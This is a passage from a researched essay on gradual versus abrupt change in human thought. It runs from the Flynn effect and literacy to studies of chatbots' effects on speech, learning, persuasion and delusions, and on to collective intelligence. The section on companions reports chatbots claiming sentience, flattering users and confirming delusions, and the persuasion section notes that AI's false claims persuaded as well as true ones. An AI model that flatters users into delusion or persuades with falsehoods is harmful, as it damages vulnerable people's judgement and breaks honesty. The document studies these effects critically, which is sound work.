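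Unlike the studies of literacy, IQ tests provide a long series of scores for whole populations. In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn showed that in many countries each generation had outscored the one before. Few people had noticed, because test publishers regularly reset the average to 100. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) pooled results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found an average gain of about 2.8 points per decade between 1909 and 2013. The gain was about four points per decade on problems with unfamiliar patterns and about two on tests of acquired knowledge.

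If average IQ scores rose three points per decade for a century, the average person at the start of that century would score about 70 by the standards at its end, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Those people ran farms, businesses and universities, so the scores cannot be a simple measure of intelligence. Flynn drew on Luria's interviews to explain the gains. Someone in 1900 who was asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns credit on the test is that both are mammals. On this view, schools and office work taught whole populations to classify things and to take hypothetical questions seriously.

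Other researchers point to better nutrition, fewer childhood infections, smaller families and more practice with tests. The evidence for schooling is strong. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by one to five points. But schooling can't explain all of the rise in scores, because infants' scores on developmental tests have risen too. The causes probably differed between countries and decades.

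In some countries the rise has reversed. Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn found that Finnish conscripts lost about two points per decade between 1997 and 2009. In Norway, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell. They found the same pattern when they compared brothers, who have the same parents, so the main cause can't be immigration or less intelligent parents having more children. The remaining possibilities are changes in schooling, leisure and media, health, or how well an old test fits what young people practise. Nobody has established which matters most.

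The rise in scores is the changing-consciousness view's best evidence that modern life has altered reasoning in entire populations. It is also an unusually clear example of gradual change. Scores rose by a fraction of a point a year, with no known threshold at which people began to reason differently, and the recent falls show that the gain is reversible.

### Jaynes and the voices of the gods

In *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976), the psychologist Julian Jaynes argued that people did not introspect until about three thousand years ago. In his account, when an earlier person faced an unfamiliar decision, one half of the brain produced advice as a voice, which the other half heard as a god and obeyed. The voices weakened as societies grew larger and as migrations and disasters threw strangers together. Writing also weakened them, because a person can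 put a written command aside. People then learned to picture an inner space in which an "I" looks back, plans and tells its own story. Jaynes's main evidence was the *Iliad*, where gods prompt the heroes at moments of decision and where he found almost no words for a conscious mind.

The philosopher Ned Block objected that Jaynes had confused consciousness with the concept of consciousness. If Homer's heroes never mention an inner life, this might show that the Greeks had no concept of it, but they could still have had an inner life, just as blood circulated long before anyone had the concept of circulation.

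Jaynes replied in a 1990 afterword that some things cannot exist until people have a concept of them. Baseball and money, for example, could not exist before people had the concepts of them, and he thought the same was true of consciousness.

Each of them is right about a different sense of "consciousness". The comparison with baseball works for telling oneself the story of one's own life, which someone may well have to learn, with the help of words for doing it. It doesn't work for experience, because a toothache hurts even a child who has no concept of pain. Jaynes excluded perception from what he meant by consciousness, and his pre-conscious people could see, learn and solve problems. So even if his history were correct, it would describe a new sense of self and not the beginning of experience.

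Jaynes's account of the history is doubtful. Oral poets work with stock scenes and phrases, as Havelock and Ong stressed, so a god who seizes a hero by the hair may be a storytelling convention. In an Egyptian text from around 1900 BC, centuries before Jaynes's date for the change, a weary man debates with his soul whether to go on living. Jaynes took the soul to be another hallucinated voice, but if texts that never mention the inner life and texts that describe it vividly both count as evidence for the theory, it is hard to see what could count against it. He also needed the change to happen separately in every isolated part of the world, and suggested that the Incas may still have been hearing voices when the Spanish arrived.

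### How long mass literacy took

Even if reading can retrain a child's brain within a year, no society has changed nearly that fast. Ong dates the first writing to about 3500 BC, in Mesopotamia, and the alphabet to about 1500 BC. For most of the time since then, only a small minority could read. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type by the 1450s. Two centuries later, about 30% of men and 10% of women in England were literate, judging by how many could sign their names, and literacy there became nearly universal only by 1900. It spread faster in New England, where more than 99% of adults could read by 1840. Historians estimate that about one adult in eight worldwide was literate in 1820, compared with about seven in eight today.

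Russia's rise in literacy was among the fastest on a large scale. The census of 1897 found that 24% of people aged nine or over could read. By 1939, after a campaign of compulsory schooling and adult classes, the Soviet figure was above 80%. The average gain was roughly one and a half percentage points per year, over a period that included a revolution, a civil war and two famines. The change was sudden compared with the previous five thousand years, and it transformed what people could do, although a peasant born in 1880 could have lived through all of it without learning to read.

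Someone who claims a phase change should be able to name an order parameter, a control parameter and a sign of abruptness. For literacy, the order parameter is the share of people who read (or, better, their scores on reasoning tasks), and the control parameter is the supply of schools and books, but the sign of abruptness is missing. Literacy spread at very different rates in different countries, largely according to how hard churches, governments and parents promoted it. No one has found a level of literacy beyond which the rest of a population suddenly learned to read, or its habits of thought suddenly changed. Feedback could have produced such a jump, since more readers make it worthwhile to print more books, which give others a reason to learn.

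## What AI is doing to human thought now

The number of people who use chatbots doesn't measure how many minds have changed. Anyone who can type can use a chatbot on the first day, so a billion people could start using one and go on thinking exactly as before. Literacy figures do measure changed minds, because learning to read takes months or years of practice. To find out whether chatbots change how people think, researchers have to test the users, and most of the useful tests date from 2025 and 2026.

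Adoption has been fast. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to figures Altman gave on stage and Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. OpenAI then claimed more than 900 million, a level CTV News dates to late February 2026. It later claimed more than a billion active users of its models.

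The number of users doubled about every eight months between the first two figures. At that pace it would have reached roughly 1.2 billion by late February 2026, so growth had slowed by then. Someone who asks for one recipe a week also counts the same in these totals as someone who talks to the chatbot for hours every night. About one weekly user in eighteen paid for a subscription.

### Chatbot words in human speech

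Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase", far more often than people did, so researchers could trace their spread. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news writing from before and after ChatGPT's release. Words that AI overuses had become more common in 26 of the languages and less common in eight, with an average rise of 15%. Like any study of written text, this is weak evidence that people have picked up the words, because journalists may have pasted them in from a chatbot.

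Unscripted speech is better evidence. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 824,634 podcast episodes of spontaneous English conversation in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which they have since extended to April 2026. They measured the share of each month's episodes that contained a given word. To estimate what that share would have been without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words that the chatbot neither favours nor avoids, and whose use had followed the same path before its release. The table shows how far "delve" departed from that estimate.

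| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| All topics | +9% | −35% |

The rise in science and technology podcasts is fairly certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. The rise in education podcasts is less certain, and there was no rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically credible for only 13.

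Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell below what it would have been without ChatGPT. By then OpenAI's newer models used the word less, and it had become notorious as a sign of AI writing, so speakers probably started to avoid it. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" has stayed high.

Yakura and colleagues call the original increase abrupt, but this is not evidence of a tipping point, because the cause was also abrupt: millions of people started using the same new product within weeks. Speakers' use of "delve" also fell later, whereas hysteresis would have kept it high.

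The change in spoken vocabulary is small in absolute terms. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22 million words from science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, and a million words is more than a hundred hours of talk. That rise was not statistically significant on its own, but the 20 words they tracked showed a moderate, significant increase overall. Synonyms such as "explore" showed no overall trend. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the increase.

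An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows that using a chatbot can change the words people say aloud. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 players had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People pick up words from human partners to about the same extent. The experiment ended after one session, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

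All this is good evidence that AI influences how people speak, but someone who says "delve" instead of "explore" may have the same thoughts as before.

### Reasoning and memory

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of AI and thinking, but one of the weaker ones. In it, 54 people wrote essays while an EEG recorded electrical activity at the scalp. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tools. Each person completed three sessions, and 18 returned for a fourth in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT.

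The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity at different points on the scalp is related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the first session, 83% of them could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Kosmyna and colleagues called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt", a term that suggests lasting harm.

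Scientists in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* warned against reading too much into so small an experiment. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the design needed about 159 participants. They also object that:

- Kosmyna's team ran up to a thousand statistical tests on the EEG data without making clear how they corrected for chance findings;
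- by one count of connections, the ChatGPT group showed more engagement than the unaided group in one frequency band;
- the preprint reports the quoting results of the fourth session in opposite directions in two places;
- the search-engine group could quote their essays as well as the unaided group, although they too had relied on a tool.

The quoting result also has a mundane explanation. People who paste in sentences have less reason to remember them than people who composed them. The result shows that they didn't do the writing, but not that they have lost the ability to do it.

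*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested ability more directly, in randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the second and better-controlled trial, participants solved eleven fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The group that had started with the assistant solved 71% of these and the other group solved 77%, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The assistant group also skipped slightly more problems, but in this trial that difference could easily be due to chance.

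Most of the loss was among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. People chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap. The people without AI also got eleven problems' worth of practice that many of the others missed, which is a more likely explanation than losing a skill in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and paid nothing extra for correct answers, so it's unclear how long the effect lasts or whether people would have tried harder if the results had mattered to them.

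Students who use AI in place of practice can fall behind over a school term. In an experiment with about 1,000 high school students, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of them GPT-4 during mathematics practice. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but in a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had practised alone. A version of the assistant that worked more like a tutor did less harm.

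The largest study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), covers ordinary students rather than volunteers in an experiment. It uses records of 3.2 million learning interactions over ten years on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things around on the screen. If AI had changed how students work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release.

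It fell by 2.8% a quarter among college students, or 27% over eleven quarters. It fell by 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, but did not change detectably among ten- and eleven-year-olds. The gap disappeared in supervised placement tests, where students could not use AI, so students had not simply become quicker at word problems.

The students had apparently learned less, too. On randomly assigned questions in supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would once have got 70% of word problems right would now get about 64%. This estimate is based on only 6,698 answers, and its confidence interval runs from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI, and several of them work for McGraw Hill, the company behind the platform. But in unsupervised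 tests, students did much better on word problems, and it is hard to think of a cause other than AI that would produce both changes.

Surveys report stronger associations, but they are weaker evidence that AI harms critical thinking, because people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) reports that Gerlich (2025) found a correlation of −0.68 between AI use and critical thinking in 666 British adults.

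Earlier tools had mixed effects. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites one study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which also declined faster over three years. But it also cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. The difference may depend on what people do with the effort they save. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas one who pastes the whole problem into an AI chatbot can skip that step too.

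### How long persuasion lasts

Chatbots can change people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to an AI system or a person.

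The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly help. In a fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased donations by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers increased them by 7 pence.

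When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits reduced the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell which partners had made things up.

Most of the persuasion wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026 and 2,782 of them rated their opinions on the policies a second time, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations was gone as well. (The team had not registered this follow-up in advance, as they had the main experiments.)

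An average shift of two points after one short chat is still impressive, and the study's follow-up is the longest so far in research on AI persuasion. But its paid participants discussed single policies with an unfamiliar chatbot. Daily conversations with the same chatbot over years matter more, and nobody has tested whether their effects fade separately or build on each other. The total effect could be large if they build, or smaller than a single conversation suggests if people get used to the chatbot's technique.

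### Companions and awakened chatbots

Some people already have that kind of relationship with a chatbot, though estimates of how many vary with the survey question. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) collects several surveys. In the United States, 16% of adults say they have used AI for social companionship, and about 8% of British adults use it for emotional purposes in a given week. In one survey of American teenagers, 52% regularly used AI for companionship, but in another only 13% used it for emotional support.

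The average effects of chatbot use seem small. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews earlier work that followed users for several weeks. In one five-week study, active users became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. In other work, people who spent longer talking to a chatbot were slightly lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. Loneliness could lead to long conversations as well as result from them.

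A few people change far more than this and become convinced that a chatbot is conscious, that it has chosen them, or that they have made a great discovery with it. The popular name is "AI psychosis", but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that this is not a recognised diagnosis, that most cases involve delusions without the other symptoms of psychosis, and that nobody has established that chatbots cause them.

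Moore and colleagues obtained 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. One user tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. Another pasted a ritual text into conversation after conversation to preserve the chatbot's personality, and the chatbot replied that the user had built "a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages and flattered or agreed excessively in more than 80%. Another AI model did most of the classifying, and it agreed with the researchers about as much as they agreed with each other. Everyone in the sample reported harm, so the logs provide examples of such conversations but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

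The available case counts don't show how common harm from chatbots is. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, a support organisation, and at least 14 deaths linked to serious cases. Moore and colleagues mention a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Many cases never reach a support group or a psychiatrist who asks about chatbots.

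It is not known how many people believe their chatbot has awakened. The closest figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users, more than half a million people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300, so a large group of users would include many people with such symptoms even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. The figure also doesn't separate people who think their chatbot has awakened from people with other symptoms.

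*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* offers a plausible mechanism. It models a user who updates their beliefs perfectly rationally while talking to a chatbot that tends to agree with them. The user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, the user becomes more confident and says so, and the chatbot supports the stronger version. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, presumably because the chatbot can still choose true statements that favor one side. The chatbot's design also matters. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), raters who read test conversations noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and encouraged delusions, while the newer GPT-5 was more likely to calm the user down, though not always.

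These cases are the closest in the evidence to the sudden personal awakening that Russell hoped the internet would spread, because a person's world view can change rapidly and completely. But several of these people lost their good judgement, which shows why Russell needed evidence that awakening brings it.

### Is thought becoming more uniform?

If hundreds of millions of people consult a few similar systems, their thinking might converge. Yakura and colleagues compare this pattern of use to early broadcasting, in which many people were connected to a few central sources. A chatbot that always uses the same word for something resembles a committed player in the naming game who plays with everyone. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a committed speaker at the centre of a network spread a word much further than an equally committed speaker placed at random.

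Works made with AI tend to resemble each other. *Four Types of LLM Reliance* notes that in Kosmyna's experiment, essays written with ChatGPT on the same topic were very similar. According to *PAUSE* (2026), novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than those who used an ordinary image search or no aid, and often copied details from Midjourney's images.

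People can produce similar work without thinking alike, however. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied programs submitted to contests on Kaggle, where data scientists compete to solve the same problems. He used one technique to compare the programs' code and another to compare their approaches to the problem. The code had become more alike, but he found no evidence that the approaches had.

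Contestants on Kaggle win by finding something the others have missed, so they have a good reason not to accept the chatbot's first idea, while a student who wants to finish an essay by midnight does not. Whether people's ideas converge may well depend on what they gain by being different, so Burtch's result is not a reason to worry less about school essays.

### Old effects in larger doses

Most of these effects resemble those of earlier media and of spending time with other people. People have always picked up words from those they talk to, forgotten what they didn't need to remember and learned less from exercises somebody else did for them. Hackenburg's AI was no better than a good debater once it had to type at a debater's speed, which suggests that its advantage came from how much it could write.

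If AI's influence on thought differs in kind from earlier influences, the most likely reason is that a chatbot replies, never tires and usually agrees with the user. A book can mislead readers but can't adapt to their responses. A flattering friend can adapt, but friends get bored, and other friends may disagree. Delusions about technology are older than AI. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 paper about patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Now the machine replies and sometimes confirms the delusion.

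Rapid change in a person's thinking predates AI. A child learns to read within a year, which changes that child far more than any chatbot has been shown to change a typical user. Chatbots have reached many more people at once, and the ALEKS records suggest that they changed how a large student population does homework within three years. That is much faster than literacy spread, but it is a more limited change than learning to read.

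### Looking for a threshold

None of these findings shows a phase change. Study time fell gradually, with no sign of a sudden collapse at any level of AI use. Rismanchian and colleagues fitted a steady decline, which would obscure a small change in the rate, but their quarterly figures also show a growing gap rather than a single break. Only the podcast vocabulary data show a clear break, which coincides with the release of a product.

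A study that could detect a threshold would follow thousands of people for many years and regularly test how they reason, remember and pay attention without AI. It would record their actual AI use rather than rely on self-reports. Its participants would come from many schools, firms and towns that took up AI at different speeds. If minds changed abruptly once, say, 60% of a community used AI every day, test scores would shift abruptly at about that level in each place, though at different dates. To test for hysteresis, the study would need some participants to give up AI for several months to see whether their old habits returned.

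No one seems to be running a study like this. The ALEKS records span a long enough period, but they cover only mathematics and don't measure AI use. The podcast archive spans almost as long but records only what people say in public. Hackenburg and colleagues did follow up with the same people, but they measured whether the effect of one conversation had lasted, not the effects of everyday use.

Some existing data series could help measure AI's effects. Norway's conscription tests, which revealed the fall in IQ scores, would show whether the trend changes among young men who had chatbots throughout secondary school. They could not show the cause without records of AI use, and people who have never used AI are becoming harder to find for comparison. There doesn't seem to be any comparable series from before 2022 on the sense of self or on experience itself, and nobody can collect that data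 now.

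## Superhuman intelligence as a network of people and machines

Some writers expect superhuman intelligence to arise from a network that includes people as well as machines, much as a shipping company can move a million containers a year although nobody in it could plan all the routes alone. Studies that test chatbot users one at a time would miss a change in what people and machines can do together. The argument began in cybernetics and evolutionary biology, and researchers at Google have recently added experiments on language models.

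### Cells, ants and people

Forming such a network would be what Turchin calls a metasystem transition. *The Metasystem Transition*, by Turchin and Cliff Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, defines the term starting with a system S of any kind, such as a cell. Several copies of S, possibly with variations, become parts of a larger system S′. If S′ has a mechanism that controls how the copies behave and multiply, the creation of S′ is a metasystem transition.

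Repeated transitions build a hierarchy in which each level controls the one below. In Turchin's version, control of position is movement, and control of movement is the simple reflex. Further up, control of mental association is human thinking, and control of thinking is culture. Turchin expected more levels to follow. *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (Heylighen and Campbell, 1995) quotes at length a 1981 passage in which he predicts that people's nervous systems will exchange information directly, a process he compares to "merging the souls of individual people into an Over-Soul".

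The definition of a metasystem transition is too broad to support that forecast. Turchin and Joslyn also count the formation of an army from conscripts and the arrival of Fortran, an early programming language, as transitions. They allow a transition with only one copy of the original system, S, as long as a new level of control appears. By this standard, humanity went through a metasystem transition when individuals first formed societies, and it goes through small ones all the time.

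Biologists have a stricter test. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a series of "major transitions" in evolution, among them the joining of genes into chromosomes, of cells into bodies and of solitary insects into colonies. Their last was the move from primate groups to human societies with language. Three features recur in the series, though not every transition has all of them:

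- things that could once reproduce alone can now do so only as part of a larger whole;
- the parts specialise;
- there is a new way of storing or passing on information.

Like Teilhard, they describe life as moving to higher levels, but they don't think this is inevitable. According to *Seven visions*, they attribute the new levels solely to natural selection. They therefore have to explain why selection among the parts, each of which could gain by cheating, doesn't wreck the whole.

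Heylighen and Campbell examine this problem for human beings. The table sets out their comparison.

| | Cells in an animal | Ants in a nest | People in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the parts reproduce independently? | Only germ cells start new bodies | Workers are normally sterile | Yes |
| Do the parts specialise? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What controls them? | Hormones, nerves, signals from neighbouring cells | Chemical signals | Mutual monitoring, morals, law, markets |
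| Do the wholes compete with one another? | Yes | Yes | No, there is only one |

Humans clearly divide labour, and they have new ways of passing on information in language and writing. But people still have their own children and compete with those they cooperate with, so Heylighen and Campbell call human society a "weakly integrated" metasystem. Each of society's controls has a weakness. Neighbours can watch each other in a village but not in a city, religious restraint weakens where people hold different beliefs, and no state can afford a policeman for every citizen.

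A more basic obstacle is the lack of competition at the world level. Nests with better-coordinated ants outlast other nests, and nations may compete in a similar way, but there is only one world society, so evolution cannot select the best organised from among rivals. Heylighen and Campbell therefore doubted Turchin's forecast of a single world government and expected integration at the world level to be "long and difficult".

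Being connected doesn't guarantee integration either. The biologist Leo Buss counted 23 ancestral groups of single-celled organisms. Seventeen of these have produced many-celled forms, but only plants, fungi and animals developed specialised cells in more than a handful of species. The internet has connected billions of people, but this evidence suggests that connecting them is easier than integrating them. *The Global Superorganism*, a later paper by Heylighen, concedes that most descriptions of communication networks as society's nervous system are still metaphors that don't analyse the mechanism.

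### Why a brain in a vat might stay ordinary

But a network can be intelligent without being as well integrated as an ant nest. Markets and scientific communities, for example, solve problems while their members compete. Heylighen relied on this looser kind of organisation in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had defended the logic of an intelligence explosion.

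Heylighen first claims that intelligence depends on rich interaction with the world. A child learning to pour water, for example, tilts the jug, sees the spill and tilts it less next time. An AI that improved itself in isolation would lack this kind of feedback, as would the brain in a vat, a philosopher's thought experiment in which a brain lives cut off from its body.

He then argues that a closed system that works on itself soon stops gaining. For example, taking square roots repeatedly, starting from 100, gives 10, 3.16, 1.78 and so on, approaching 1. Another example is an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into efficient machine code. It can translate itself, and the new copy may run faster, but the copy still translates in the same way, so a second round produces the same code and no further gain.

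The global brain is people, computers and their connections, regarded as one system. Billions of people and sensors keep supplying it with new observations. Heylighen concludes that superhuman intelligence will arise in this system, and that a stand-alone AI will never catch up with it.

The square root is a poor guide to self-improvement because the result of repeating an operation depends on which operation it is. Repeated squaring is just as closed, but it turns 10 into 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. The compiler is a better example because it has a limitation that self-improvement would have to overcome. It makes programs faster without getting better at finding improvements. An AI researcher who discovers a better way to train AI researchers doesn't have that limitation, though good ideas may still become harder to find.

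Some closed systems have also become superhuman. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. It then won all 100 games against an earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The rules of Go determine who wins, so the program could check every idea inside the computer. Heylighen's argument is therefore weakest for games, and probably for mathematics and much programming, where a computer can do the checking. It is strongest where someone has to run an experiment and wait for the result, as with testing a new drug.

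### The forecast and the record

Heylighen based his argument partly on the record of stand-alone AI, where he saw "little or no spectacular progress", and he expected that the gap between it and the network would never shrink. Soon afterwards, in the autumn of 2012, a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and researchers in the field changed direction. By 2026 a single model could write working software, answer graduate-level science questions and, in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, out-argue champion debaters.

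It is hard to say exactly how far the gap has closed, because a network that includes the AI can never be less capable than the AI, and in that sense Heylighen's forecast can't be wrong. The forecast becomes testable if the AI is compared with the network's other members. Stand-alone models have gained a great deal of ground since 2012 on people who use search engines and one another's help.

Heylighen's defenders can reply, with good reason, that these systems were never isolated from the world. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that modern AI depends on libraries, the web, tens of thousands of people who rate its answers, and users who know what to ask. In their view, someone who gets a chatbot's help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Many current systems also search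 the web, run programs and send messages, so they act through the network as well as learn from it.

This saves the claim that intelligence needs the world, and may explain why language models advanced when earlier stand-alone programs did not, but it doesn't save the forecast about where superhuman intelligence will be. Isaac Newton also learned from other people's books, but that did not make the *Principia* the work of everyone who had written them. A model trained on the writing of millions of people can run on one company's computers without their further involvement.

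### Debate inside a model

Evans and colleagues make a different argument for a collective singularity. They think every earlier explosion of intelligence created a new social unit rather than a better individual brain. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding their effect on the whole economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. Evans and colleagues expect AI to create the next such social unit, and claim that a miniature version is already visible inside a single model.

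The evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The team gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and similar subjects to four ordinary language models and two reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The team then used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four kinds of conversational behaviour in the written reasoning.

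The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each behaviour appeared in the reasoning models than in closely related ordinary models. The comparison adjusts for text length, since each behaviour has more chances to appear in a longer text.

| Behaviour in the written reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a question and answers it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
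| Moves to a different viewpoint | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Sets viewpoints against each other | no increase reported | +29.3 |
| Reconciles them | +19.1 | +34.4 |

The differences are large, and the judge's counts agreed fairly well with a human reader's and closely with a second AI model's. But the results depend heavily on the definitions. A remark such as "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives, though one person might say the same thing on finding a mistake in her own sums. Models trained to get answers right learn to check their work, and this method records some of that checking as conversation.

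The judge also divided the reasoning into separate characters. In one attempt to reword the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", it found seven, including an enthusiastic inventor of alternatives and an anxious, disagreeable character who objected when a version added new ideas. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of real public debates with the speakers' names removed. It estimated the number of speakers well and matched 82% of the words to the right speaker in debates with two speakers and 69% in those with four. This shows that the judge can tell real speakers apart, but not that it can recognise when there is only one.

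### Turning up the surprise

The next experiment tested whether conversational behaviour affects accuracy. It used a much smaller model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and has eight billion parameters, the numbers set by training. The team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler patterns called features, to look for features typical of conversation. They chose one that becomes active at words like "Oh!", when a speaker expresses surprise or realises something. About 66% of its activity in ordinary text occurs in conversations.

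They then added this feature to the model's internal activity at every word it wrote, a technique called steering. They tested it on arithmetic puzzles in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 puzzles, accuracy was 27.1% without steering and 54.8% with it. When they steered in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

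Steering the surprise feature, which produced the doubling, helped much more than steering features picked at random. Random conversational features also did about four percentage points better than random features of other kinds. Steering made the model check its results, backtrack and break problems into smaller goals more often. In a statistical model, these habits accounted for about a fifth of the improvement, and the rest was unexplained.

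The experiment's implications for debate are less clear. A feature that makes a model write "Oh!" may simply stop it from settling on its first answer. Suppressing the feature also made the model less conversational, yet its score fell by only about three points, less than one would expect if the model's existing ability depended heavily on internal debate.

In a third set of experiments, the team trained a model with three billion parameters on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and its output began to include self-questioning and objections, although the team did not reward these. The team first trained other copies on either dialogues between characters or monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 training steps, the copies trained on dialogues solved about 38% of puzzles and the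 others 28%. With a different small model the gap was wider, at 40% to 18% after 150 steps. With the first model, however, the copy trained without dialogues eventually caught up.

Together these results make it plausible that back-and-forth reasoning helps models solve problems. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion, and they note that the training experiments used small models and simple tasks. Evans and colleagues make a stronger claim, that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of frontier reasoning models on hard tasks. But only the steering and training experiments test causation, and they used small models and mostly an arithmetic puzzle. For the large models, the evidence is only a statistical association between conversation and accuracy.

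### When more agents help

Debate between separate agents should be easier to study than debate inside one. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) makes the optimistic case that a large enough group of ordinary agents could in theory match a single "super-agent" with perfect knowledge. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the best-known version of this idea in 1785. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

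Independence is essential here. If all 101 are copies that always make the same mistake, the majority is right only 60% of the time. For partly shared mistakes, let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two agents. When their estimates are averaged, n agents are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, a group of 101 is worth about 4.8 independent agents, and a group of 10,000 is worth about 5. Adding copies of the same model therefore soon stops helping, unless they divide up the work or have access to different information.

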